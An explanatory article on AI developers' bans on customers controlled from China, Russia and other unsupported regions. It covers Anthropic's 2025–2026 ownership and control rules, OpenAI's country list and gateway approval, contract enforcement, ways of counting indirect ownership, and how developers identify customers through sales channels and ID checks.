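# AI developers' own bans on customers controlled by adversary states

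## What a developer's ban on customers is

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, barred any company more than half owned by firms headquartered in China, Russia or another place Anthropic does not serve, wherever that company operates. A firm in Beijing was already barred from using Claude, and the change extended the ban to its subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), explained that businesses from the restricted places had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. No major US AI company had taken such a step before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years at international firms in China, agreed in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled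 firms amid AI security concerns*, but he spoke only of a "formal, public prohibition", so other companies may have refused such customers without announcing it.

A developer's ban on customers controlled by adversary states is a private rule that the developer writes itself. Anthropic, which wrote one, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains and sells access to the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Google are others. The states are usually China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The US government and some developers call them "adversary states", but this is not a term of international law.

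### How developers sell access

Anthropic's customers use Claude without receiving a copy of it. A model like Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets in training and keeps on servers that it or a partner runs. The customer sends text to those servers and gets text back. The simplest way to do this is through an app, either by opening Claude.ai or ChatGPT in a browser or by installing a tool such as Claude Code, which writes and runs software. A company that wants to build a model into its own product uses the application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer issues a secret key that ties each request to a paying account.

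Many businesses would rather buy through a cloud company they already use, and Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Resellers and gateways also pass other people's requests on to a developer's model, with or without the developer's permission, and some offer several companies' models through a single interface. People in that trade estimated the Russian corporate market for such platforms at about 3 billion roubles a year, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). Anthropic applies its regional rules to all these routes, including the cloud platforms and authorised resellers.

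A developer can enforce a ban when it hosts the model. Every request goes through its servers, so it can cut off a customer by disabling the customer's account or key. The maker of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the weights for anyone to download, and users can then run their own copies. The maker can change the licence for later versions, but it cannot disable copies that users have already downloaded.

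Even for a hosted model, withdrawing access only prevents future use of the model. The customer keeps any code and answers they have saved. This matters for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, because someone who has collected enough answers no longer needs the account.

### Place, ownership and conduct

The oldest ground for refusing customers is their location. A developer publishes a supported-regions policy, which lists the countries where people may use its services, and bars use everywhere else. OpenAI warns in *Supported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend an account for using its services, or offering them to others, outside the listed countries. The rule depends on where the user is, so an engineer from Chicago may use ChatGPT at home but not from a hotel in Shanghai.

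OpenAI and Anthropic both leave China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela off their lists of supported countries. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, but Anthropic does not, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), a Russian regional report that draws on the agency RIA Novosti. A country's absence does not always reflect a judgement about security. Canada, for example, was not among the 95 countries where Anthropic opened Claude.ai in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries*.

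In 2025, Anthropic began restricting customers based on who owns them, as well as where they are. Vedomosti reports that employees of a Russian company may not use Claude even while they work from a country where it is officially available. OpenAI's country list has no ownership test and covers only where people use or offer the service.

A developer can also ban a customer for its conduct, regardless of where the customer is based or who owns it. Anthropic reported in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules already prohibited this in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new policy puts those provisions under one heading and covers both political and commercial deception. An advertising agency in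 Ohio that ran such a network would break the same rule as a propaganda office in Moscow.

Exclusion by place and exclusion by ownership are both status-based, because the developer refuses the customer for who it is, where it is or who owns it. A Singapore software firm with a Chinese majority owner is refused even if it has never broken a rule and only wants help with its payroll code. Closing a propaganda office's account because it ran fake accounts is conduct-based exclusion. An ownership record or an identity document can justify a status-based refusal before the customer's first request. To exclude a customer for conduct, the developer usually has to see what the customer did with the model, and some of the harm may have happened by then.

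### The contract behind a ban

A developer's ban on customers is a term of its contract with them. A business that signs up for Claude accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate the usage policy and the supported-regions policy, so a breach of either policy is a breach of the contract. The business must also keep its own users within the rules, answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity, and get approval before reselling the service. Individuals accept similar conditions in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic can set these terms because a private company in the United States may generally choose whom it sells to, within the limits of competition and anti-discrimination law.

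The developer enforces the rule by closing the account. Anthropic may suspend a business customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer, or one of the customer's users, is violating the policies. It commits to reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. To end the contract for a material breach, it must give 30 days' notice with details, and the customer can keep the contract by fixing the breach within that time. A company could remove a stray user in 30 days but could hardly change its parent company. Anthropic may also end the contract for convenience, without any breach, on 30 days' notice. Consumers have even less protection, because Anthropic reserves the right to suspend their access at any time without notice, though it offers a way to appeal.

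A business that disputes a closure must first try to settle informally. If 45 days pass without a settlement, either side may take the dispute to a single arbitrator. The arbitrator sits in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else. By accepting the terms, the customer gives up the right to a jury trial and to any class action.

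Neither contract sets a fine, and breaking a developer's regional policy is not in itself a crime. Anthropic could sue a business that deceived it, seeking damages or an injunction. But its commercial terms limit each side's liability, apart from certain claims by third parties, to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. For a company caught hiding its owner, the likely consequence is therefore losing its account. A separate clause of the same terms covers US export controls and sanctions, which do carry government penalties.

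A developer's ban binds only the parties to the developer's contracts, need not name anyone in public, and can change whenever the developer rewrites its policy. A government listing, by contrast, formally names a firm or person and legally restricts dealings with it, with penalties for violations.

### From country lists to ownership

AI developers limited their products to listed countries from the start. Anthropic already had a list of supported countries when it expanded to 95 countries in 2023. In March 2024, it set terms for customers who used Claude on Google's cloud, which restricted them and their users to supported countries (Anthropic, 2024). Customers therefore could not avoid the list by buying through Google, at least under the terms.

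OpenAI had never included China on its list of supported places, and in June 2024 it moved to enforce that list more strictly. It sent memos to developers in China about plans to block their access from July, according to social media screenshots cited by BNN Bloomberg (2024). A spokeswoman confirmed that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from places it did not support. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, promptly invited the affected developers to switch to the Chinese companies' models. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that the stricter measures would start on 9 July.

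One developer who received a notice posted about it in *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum. OpenAI's support staff had told the developer that probably about 5% of the app's traffic came from China, Hong Kong and Macau. The app ran on Cloudflare, a network that executes code in data centres around the world. Another participant guessed that a visitor in an unsupported place had reached a nearby Cloudflare machine, which then called OpenAI from there. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that OpenAI checked where requests appeared to come from. A Chinese-owned company with servers in Singapore would have passed such a check. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 covered such companies.

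Both companies tightened their rules again in late 2026. On 8 October Anthropic announced new policy texts, in force from 12 November. These bar organisations registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, as well as those controlled by people or organisations from such a region. Anthropic described this as a clarification of its existing rules. On 21 October OpenAI notified businesses that connect users directly to its models, such as model routers and AI gateways, that they would need its approval from 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). They would also have to meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

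EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that several users described new identity prompts around the date the policy took effect. Some said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others said they had shown one and kept their access. By 12 November Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed, so nobody outside the company could tell how many customers the rule had removed.

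### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's first argument for the ownership rule, made in its 2025 announcement, is legal. It argued that companies controlled by authoritarian states face legal requirements that can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these are hard to resist wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. If that is right, a subsidiary's good record offers little assurance, because the pressure would come through its parent company. Anthropic therefore restricts customers based on ownership rather than waiting for misconduct.

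A state that pressured a subsidiary using Claude, however, would gain only the subsidiary's data, the answers it had received and whatever it had built with them, because the subsidiary never holds Claude's weights. Anthropic argues that what the subsidiary builds could itself be dangerous, because it could use Claude to develop applications that end up serving an adversary's military or intelligence services. Anthropic presented this as a possibility and cited no case of it in the announcement.

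The other worry is distillation. In its simplest form, a company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company doesn't need the original weights, and it avoids some of the work of finding out how to get good answers. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when others do it at scale against their terms. Anthropic's contract already forbids all customers, including American ones, from training competing models on Claude, so the ownership rule adds no contractual protection against distillation. It may still help in practice, because collecting training data in bulk can look much like heavy ordinary use, and a developer that turns away the companies it most suspects has fewer customers to watch.

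Security and commerce are hard to separate here. Anthropic worried, in the same sentence in which it raised distillation, that these companies would compete globally with technology firms from the United States and allied countries. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that the company said it tightened its policy in 2026 because it was preparing for a stock-market listing and wanted to be rid of customers who break the regional policy. Vedomosti's report on the same policy does not mention this explanation. OpenAI's spokeswoman said in 2024 how the company would block unsupported regions, but did not mention armies, spies or rival models.

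## Which companies count as controlled by an adversary state

Anthropic's ownership rule is based on where a company's owners are, so it can cover a company in which no government owns a share. Anthropic refuses a Singapore software firm owned by a private investor in Shanghai just as it refuses one owned by a Chinese ministry. Its stated reason is that authoritarian states can put legal pressure on companies, and that concern applies to private owners as well as public ones.

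The rule contains no list of adversary states either. Any country or region missing from Anthropic's list of supported places counts as unsupported, according to the policy text quoted by 72news.ru, so a majority owner in Yemen has the same effect as one in China. The excluded places include parts of countries, such as Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, according to *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT that the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar republished. If the ownership rule treats these regions like countries, a Warsaw firm owned by a Ukrainian living in one of them would be ineligible, regardless of which side controlled her town.

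### From the 2025 announcement to the 2026 policy

The table compares Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud with the 2025 announcement and the Supported Regions Policy in force since 12 November 2026. The last column is based on the description in EconoTimes.

| | March 2024 terms | September 2025 announcement | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the user | Supported countries only | Supported countries only | Supported countries only |
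| Company's registration or headquarters | No test | No separate test | Either one in an unsupported region is enough for a ban |
| Ownership | No test | More than 50%, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions | A majority stake in the hands of people or organisations there |
| Control | No test | An ownership structure that subjects the company to control from an unsupported region | Control by people or organisations there |

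The 2025 announcement and the 2026 policy both bar the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, but the 2025 text was less clear about firms that belong to one person. Suppose a woman in Shanghai owns 60% of a design studio in Lisbon. The 2025 announcement banned companies whose ownership structures subject them to control from an unsupported region, and a 60% owner in Shanghai plainly has control. However, the announcement gave the example of firms that belong to other companies, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) likewise described the owners as "entities". Someone going by that example alone could have concluded that the studio was still allowed to use Claude. Anthropic calls the 2026 text a clarification, which is a fair word for this change because the new policy removes the doubt by naming people as well as organisations.

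The word "controlled" fits less well for a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary. Suppose a carmaker in Stuttgart wholly owns a company registered in Shanghai, which sends an engineer to Stuttgart for a year. Neither the 2025 ownership wording nor the location test kept her from using Claude, because her employer's owners are German and she is working in a supported country. Under the 2026 policy, her employer's registration in China is enough to exclude her, while a colleague in the same office who works for the parent company may use Claude.

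Anthropic may already have treated such companies as excluded. In 2025, TRT World carried a report by the news agency AFP saying that companies based in China could not get Anthropic's commercial services even before the ownership rule. The registration test may also be older than November 2026. Al-Manar relays a claim by the Russian technology site Rozetked that the same provisions were in a version of the policy dated 12 May 2026. If this third-hand claim is right, the November text mostly restates the May version, and Anthropic made the substantive change between the September 2025 announcement and 12 May 2026.

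### Control without a majority

Press accounts of the 2026 policy differ on whether an owner with less than half of a company can bring it under the ban. EconoTimes describes a majority stake or control, so either is enough. 72news.ru and the Russian technology site the-geek.ru also present ownership and control as alternatives. But Vedomosti refers to "predominant" control and Kommersant to "majority" control, and under either wording a company with a 40% owner in Moscow might still be allowed as a customer.

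An ambiguous phrase could explain the difference. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes the excluded organisations as "incorporated, headquartered, majority-owned or controlled there". "Majority" could apply to both "owned" and "controlled", or only to "owned".

There is more support for the view that control is enough by itself. Al-Manar's paraphrase lists a controlling stake and the exercise of control separately. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic banned companies whose ownership structures subject them to control from an unsupported region, and wrote that this "includes" firms more than 50% owned from there. The word "includes" suggests that majority ownership is an example of such control, not a requirement. If the 2026 policy only clarifies the 2025 rule, as Anthropic maintains, it should still cover control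 through a smaller stake.

Neither the 2025 announcement nor the press accounts define control. A company with a 40% Russian owner could therefore dispute a ban in arbitration, since arbitrators and courts often read an unclear standard contract against the party that wrote it. It might still lose its account, because Anthropic can also end the contract without cause. The vagueness mostly hurts customers, who can't tell in advance whether they may build a product on Claude.

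### Counting indirect ownership

The 2025 announcement covers firms owned "directly or indirectly" but doesn't say how to measure an indirect stake. For example, if a Beijing firm owns 60% of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore firm, the announcement doesn't explain how to calculate the Beijing firm's stake in the Singapore firm.

One way to count ownership is to multiply the stakes. The Beijing firm then owns 36% of the Singapore firm (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36), which is less than half, so the Singapore firm could use Claude. This method measures how much of the Singapore firm's payouts each owner gets. If the Singapore firm pays $100 in dividends, the holding company receives $60, and the Beijing firm's share of that is $36.

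Another way is to trace control link by link. The Beijing firm has 60% of the votes in the holding company, so it can choose the holding company's board. That board casts 60% of the votes in the Singapore firm, so it can choose the Singapore firm's board. The Beijing firm therefore decides who runs the Singapore firm, and Anthropic would refuse the Singapore firm as a customer.

The gap between the two methods grows with every holding company in the chain. If each owner holds 51% of the next company, the multiplied stake falls to 26% after two links, 13% after three and less than 7% after four, although the owner at the top can still choose every board. With two equal stakes, each must be about 71% before their product passes 50%. If a rule only multiplied stakes, a Chinese group could therefore make many of its subsidiaries eligible by adding one more company in between and selling outsiders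 30% at each level.

Tracing control can leave out firms that multiplying ownership stakes would include. Suppose the Beijing firm owns 49% of the Singapore firm directly, and also owns 20% of the Luxembourg company, which holds the other 51% of the Singapore firm. The Beijing firm's combined stake in the Singapore firm is 49% + (20% × 51%) = 59.2%, so it would receive most of the profits. But the Luxembourg company can outvote the Beijing firm, whose 20% stake would not normally give it control of the Luxembourg company. Anyone who looked only at control would therefore let the Singapore firm use Claude.

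Anthropic's legal argument supports tracing control. If the Chinese authorities wanted the Singapore firm's data, they would pressure whoever appoints its managers, and dividends would hardly matter. Anthropic also worried about Chinese companies competing with American ones, which is a reason to trace who receives the profits. If majority ownership and control are alternatives in the 2026 policy, Anthropic could apply both methods and refuse a firm that fails either.

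*Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, compares the wording of Anthropic's policy to the ownership and control provisions common in sanctions and export-control rules. Governments that run sanctions usually publish guidance on how to combine ownership stakes. No press account of Anthropic's policy mentions comparable guidance, so a customer with a complicated ownership chain has to ask Anthropic or guess whether the policy applies.

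#### Joint ventures and groups of owners

If the Beijing firm and a German partner each owned half of a joint venture, Anthropic's 2025 threshold of "more than 50%" would not cover it, but the "50% or more" threshold in US Treasury sanctions would. A "majority stake" also means more than half, so under the 2026 policy the venture would be ineligible only if the Beijing firm controlled it. Each partner can block a decision, but neither can force one through. The Beijing firm's veto may still be enough to extract a concession, such as access to the venture's data. Anthropic would have a much stronger case for refusing the venture if the partners' agreement gave the Beijing firm a casting vote or the right to name the chief executive.

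Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reported in 2025 that the ban included joint ventures "under Chinese ownership", which leaves unclear whether it covers a venture owned equally by Chinese and other investors. It also counted "any portfolio companies" of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms cut off. That goes further than Anthropic's text, since a technology group may own 5% of a start-up without having any control over how it is run.

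When a firm has several small owners from an adversary state, a developer must decide whether to add their stakes together. Suppose three Chinese companies each own 20% of a firm in Toronto, and its Canadian founder owns the other 40% and runs it. The founder is the largest shareholder, but the Chinese stakes total 60%. Both of Anthropic's texts refer to owners in the plural, as "companies" in 2025 and as people or organisations in EconoTimes' account of the 2026 policy. Read literally, they allow Anthropic to add the stakes together and refuse to serve the firm.

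Adding the owners' stakes together makes sense if the owners might act together. The Chinese government could pressure all three Chinese companies and so direct 60% of the votes. If the three owners were instead in China, Russia and Venezuela, no single government could do that, and the danger Anthropic describes would be much smaller. The literal wording covers both firms because it requires only that the owners be in unsupported regions, not that they all be in the same one.

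### Owners who are hard to place

Most shareholders of a Chinese group listed abroad may live outside China. For example, a company run from Hangzhou could trade in New York, with investors outside China owning 70% of its shares. If Anthropic traced ownership up to individual investors, the company's Singapore subsidiary would count as mostly owned by investors outside China. Under the 2025 text, the test is instead where the parent company has its headquarters. The subsidiary is therefore ineligible because the Hangzhou company owns it, regardless of who owns the Hangzhou company.

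A minority owner can also control a company when the other shares are scattered among small shareholders who don't all vote. If a Moscow investor owns 45% of a company in Dubai, small shareholders own the other 55%, and only 70% of the small shareholders' votes are cast, those votes come to 38.5% of the total. The investor then wins every vote decided by a simple majority. Generally, an owner with a share *s* outvotes all the others together when *s* is greater than *t* × (1 − *s*), where *t* is the fraction of the others' votes that are cast. A stake of just over 41% is enough at 70% turnout, and a stake of 29% is enough at 40% turnout. The dispute over "majority control" matters most in this situation, because the investor decides what the company does but has a majority only when enough of the other shareholders don't vote.

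Special voting shares can give control of a company to someone who owns little of it. A founder in Shanghai might hold ten of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, while outside investors hold the other 90, with one vote each. She would own 10% of the company but cast 100 of its 190 votes, or 52.6%. The company would pass a test based on ownership alone but fail one based on control. It would also fail the test in the 2025 announcement, because the voting shares are part of the ownership structure that gives her control.

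Control by contract is a harder case under the 2025 text. Suppose two Singaporeans own all the shares in a firm but have signed an agreement that lets a Beijing company appoint the directors and collect the profits. Companies in China have long used similar contracts to give foreign investors the benefits of businesses that Chinese law does not let them own. The Beijing company owns no part of the Singapore firm, so Anthropic would have had to stretch the words "ownership structures" to refuse the firm in 2025. The 2026 policy covers the firm if control counts separately from ownership. It is much less clear how to treat a company that merely depends on a Chinese lender or on one large Chinese customer, since either could make demands but would have no formal right to run the company.

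In an investment fund, outside investors supply most of the money, but a manager decides what to buy and how to vote the shares. If a fund owns 80% of a London start-up and Chinese investors supplied 70% of the fund's money, they indirectly own 56% of the start-up (70% of 80%). But they have no vote in it if the fund's manager is an independent firm in Singapore. If the manager were instead in Shanghai and supplied 2% of the fund's money, with American pension funds supplying the rest, the Chinese share of the start-up would be only 1.6%, but that manager would vote the fund's 80% stake.

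Anthropic's legal argument supports refusing the start-up with the Shanghai manager. The start-up with the Singapore manager is harder to decide on, because Chinese investors in the manager's current fund could threaten to withhold money from the next one. Funds rarely publish the names of their investors, so the start-up may not know whose money it has taken.

### Founders and employees abroad

The ban may or may not cover a Berlin company that is 70% owned by a Russian founder who has moved there. EconoTimes describes owners who are in an unsupported region, which suggests that residence matters. On that reading, the company became eligible when the founder settled in Germany. 72news.ru instead refers to "citizens" of unsupported states, in which case his Russian citizenship would exclude the company for as long as he owned most of it. Vedomosti writes of people "from" such states, which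 could mean residents or citizens.

Residence fits Anthropic's reasoning better, although not perfectly. A state has most power over people and property within its borders. It can also put pressure on emigrants by threatening their relatives or refusing to renew their passports, but it can do this to engineers as well as owners, and the policy does not exclude engineers for their citizenship. the-geek.ru reports that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude. An independent firm in Amsterdam can therefore hire Russian and Chinese programmers without losing access. Users have given mixed reports of what happened after they showed a Chinese passport, so it is unclear whether Anthropic applies the rule this way.

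The US government has used nationality as a test. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to verify their users' nationality. Even a company that knows who owns it would have to collect personal information about each employee to apply such a test.

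Kommersant reports that the ban applies to an excluded company's employees whatever their nationality, so a German accountant in Munich cannot use Claude in her job for a Moscow company. It is less clear whether she may use it at home to plan a holiday. 72news.ru reports that the restriction extends to all employees of a company registered or headquartered in an unsupported country, wherever they are, which could include their private accounts. But the reports also describe the ban as one on organisations, and an employee planning her holiday is not acting for one. She cannot avoid the ban by doing her employer's work on a personal subscription, because Anthropic's consumer terms bind individual users to the same regional policy.

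Al-Manar reports that people physically in an unsupported region may not use Claude, even if Anthropic serves their organisation elsewhere. If a start-up moves its registration, headquarters and owners from Shenzhen to Singapore but leaves its programmers behind, the managers in Singapore may use Claude but the programmers may not.

The ban also covers the customers of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both "Customer and its Users" to comply with the Supported Regions Policy. Suppose a software company in Denver builds Claude into an accounting program and sells it to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group. The Denver company is eligible, but the subsidiary, as one of its users, is not. To comply with its contract, the Denver company has to find out who owns its customers, which is unusual for an ordinary software seller. Marks & Clerk advised businesses that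 build on Claude to check whether their own terms of use deal adequately with user conduct that could put them in breach of Anthropic's policy, and it makes sense to check that those terms deal with users' ownership too.

### Other developers' rules

In July 2026 Anthropic described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to companies controlled from China, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports the claim, which Anthropic made in response to a Financial Times investigation into how Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, still accessed Claude. Anthropic had an interest in looking strict at the time, and its claim was about having the rule, not how well the rule works.

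OpenAI's country list is consistent with the claim because it has no ownership test. It does not prevent a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore from using ChatGPT there. As EconoTimes describes it, OpenAI's new approval requirement for model routers and gateways does not add an ownership test either. OpenAI could reject a Chinese-owned gateway's application, but that would be a decision about one applicant rather than a published rule for all customers.

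Microsoft develops its own models and sells other developers' models through its Azure cloud. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that some Chinese companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries with Azure accounts. Microsoft therefore probably did not bar all Chinese-owned firms from its cloud. This evidence is indirect and concerns cloud accounts in general, not the terms on which Microsoft offers its own models.

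For Google, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, the claim depends on Anthropic's own statement, which, as Free Press Journal reports it, did not compare the companies' terms. The descriptions of Anthropic's rule as the first of its kind date from September 2025, so they cannot show whether a rival adopted a similar rule in the next ten months. The lawyer Nicholas Cook told AFP at the time that the move would raise the question of whether others should do the same, TRT World reported.

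Published terms cannot fully show which companies a developer excludes, because large customers often negotiate private contracts and a developer can turn away a Chinese-owned buyer without announcing a policy. Meta and Mistral have released some models as open weights, and an ownership rule for those models could only be a condition of the licence.

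## How a developer finds out who its customer is

An ownership rule works only if the developer can connect an account to a company and the company to its owners. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, and the firm signs up for Claude on Anthropic's website. Anthropic's policy excludes the firm, but an ordinary sign-up gives Anthropic little more than a name, an email address and a payment method, none of which reveals who owns the firm.

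### From sign-up to the first doubts

The firm starts by describing itself, and its contract requires the description to be true. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) required customers to keep their account information accurate and barred them from reselling access to their accounts. Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic has prohibited businesses that build Claude into their own services from misrepresenting the product or its end users, according to iXBT's *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). Such a term lets a developer close an account after discovering a lie, without having to show that the customer did anything harmful with the model, but it does not help the developer discover the lie. The Singapore firm may not need to lie, because it is a Singapore company with a Singapore address.

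The developer also has payment and location data, such as the country of the bank that issued a card, the billing address on an invoice, and the internet address each request comes from, which usually corresponds to a rough location. These details help a developer apply a country list, and they can contradict what a customer has declared. For the Singapore firm, they all correctly point to Singapore but don't show who owns the firm. They can also cast suspicion on someone who is eligible at home but has travelled to an unsupported country.

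Anthropic has to look outside the account to find the Beijing company. Most countries keep a register of companies, but they differ in what they publish. Britain lets anyone look up the people with significant control of a company. Singapore sells the names of a private company's direct shareholders but shows its register of ultimate controllers only to the authorities. Such a search would reveal a direct 60% stake. Tracing a chain of companies across several countries takes several searches, which a developer can do for a large contract but hardly for every small monthly subscription.

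Anthropic's identity check covers businesses as well as individuals. According to the help page *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks organisations for their legal name, address and business registration number, and for a photo ID from the person who completes the check. Anthropic can use the number to confirm where the company is registered, which is one of the tests in the November 2026 policy. The list does not include shareholders, so Anthropic has to get their names from a register, a data supplier or the customer. It can ask the customer because its terms, even those for schools, require customers to answer reasonable requests for information.

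A developer can also watch how an account behaves, such as how heavily it is used and whether one personal account seems to serve many people. Developers disclose little about these signals because the details would help the people they want to exclude. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require an identity check after access from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale. An account's behaviour can reveal both of these, but it rarely reveals who owns the customer. The Singapore firm's requests for help with its invoicing software look like any other small firm's. Behavioural signals are more useful against influence and hacking operations, because the conduct itself breaks the rules.

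### What each sales channel shows

The developer gets all of this information only when it sells directly. If the Singapore firm buys the same model elsewhere, another company collects some of that information.

| Where the firm buys | Who holds its account and payment details | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The user's details, connection and conversations |
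| The developer's own API | The developer | The business that holds the key and the requests it sends, but its end users only if the business identifies them |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI | The cloud company | For Claude, neither requests nor answers, unless Anthropic has designated the model for safety review |
| A reseller or gateway | The reseller or gateway | The intermediary's account and the requests it forwards, usually without the names of the people who wrote them |

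On a cloud platform, the customer's relationship is with the host. Amazon and Google rent out AI models through Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI, respectively. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers of these services pay the host, and the technology Anthropic supplies gives Anthropic no access to any customer's instance, which is the customer's own closed-off use of the service, including what the customer types and what Claude answers. The clause does not cover Microsoft's cloud.

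Many businesses want this arrangement. A bank, for example, may choose a cloud platform because the model's developer cannot read the bank's data there. But this also means Anthropic lacks the behavioural signals it would have on its own servers. Amazon knows far more about the Singapore firm on Bedrock than Anthropic does, although Anthropic's regional rules still apply to the firm. The customer terms do not require Amazon or Google to check who owns a buyer. Any such requirement would be in their own contracts with Anthropic.

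Anthropic may keep and review what customers send to certain models, which it calls "Covered Models", and what they get back, even if it had promised a customer not to keep such data. This also applies on cloud platforms. These reviews help Anthropic find dangerous uses, but prompts seldom reveal who owns the customer. The same terms allow for optional programmes in which customers apply for access to particular models or capabilities. Applications could reveal more about ownership, because Anthropic can ask about it before granting access.

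Gateways separate the developer from the user even when nobody is hiding anything. Clemson University runs one for its researchers, who need an approved allocation, a key from the university and access to the campus network to use it. The university forwards each request to OpenAI, which receives the text without necessarily learning who wrote it. The university records accounting data but does not log prompts or answers, so it and OpenAI would have to match their records to trace a suspicious request to a person.

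Commercial gateways do this on a much larger scale. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers, and it handled about 115 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in the week to 6 September 2026. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超* (一色, 2026) puts this at about 23 times the volume of a year earlier, based on OpenRouter's public data. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 12.9 trillion of those tokens, or about 11%. The people and programs using Luna this way have accounts with OpenRouter and don't need one with OpenAI.

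A gateway may also apply its own rules, which may differ from the developer's. According to Rambler's *Популярный агрегатор нейросетей OpenRouter отказался от денег россиян*, OpenRouter stopped accepting payments by any method from accounts registered in Russia, but let their owners spend their remaining balance. A country list like Anthropic's would have ended their access immediately.

Another gateway, Merge, specifically restricts access to Anthropic's models. Its *Provider access* states that organisations that joined its free or standard paid plan on or after 4 September 2026 cannot use Claude until they are granted access. The restriction depends on who made the model, so it covers Claude on Bedrock as well as on Anthropic's own servers. Organisations that joined earlier keep their access permanently, so the rule would not have stopped the Singapore firm if it had opened its account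 in August.

### OpenAI's approval rule for gateways

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required prior review and approval for anyone who operates a "model-access intermediary platform" or another service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly. An app does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features. For example, a travel site with an assistant that answers questions about hotels is exempt, but a service that lets customers pick a model and send it anything needs approval. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a code editor that lets programmers choose between several models and passes on their prompts almost unchanged.

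EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved gateways must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently across their services. OpenAI says it wants safeguards to be consistent wherever people reach its models. The policy sets out no criteria for approval and does not require a gateway to find out who owns its customers. OpenAI could add that requirement when it approves a particular gateway. Otherwise it will know which companies pass on requests, but not necessarily much more about the people who send them.

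Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit applications built on its models and wait for approval, according to the policy's changelog. The following month, it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. The 2026 rule brings approval back only for gateways. There are far fewer gateways than applications, so OpenAI can plausibly review them one at a time. It can also enforce the rule by closing a gateway's account, which cuts off everyone who reaches OpenAI's models through that gateway. OpenAI may be reluctant to do this because law-abiding customers would lose access too.

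Anthropic already required approval for resale, and its November 2026 usage policy also bans making money from personal accounts and reselling subscriptions through third-party proxies, iXBT reports. Anthropic can therefore close a reseller's account without proving that anyone behind it was ineligible.

### Identity checks at Anthropic

Anthropic began asking some consumer users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026 and set out the framework in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). Most users never see the request. The Russian outlet The Insider reported in *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации по российскому загранпаспорту* (2026) that Anthropic sends it after suspicious activity and sometimes as a random check. Anthropic's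 stated reasons are access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures.

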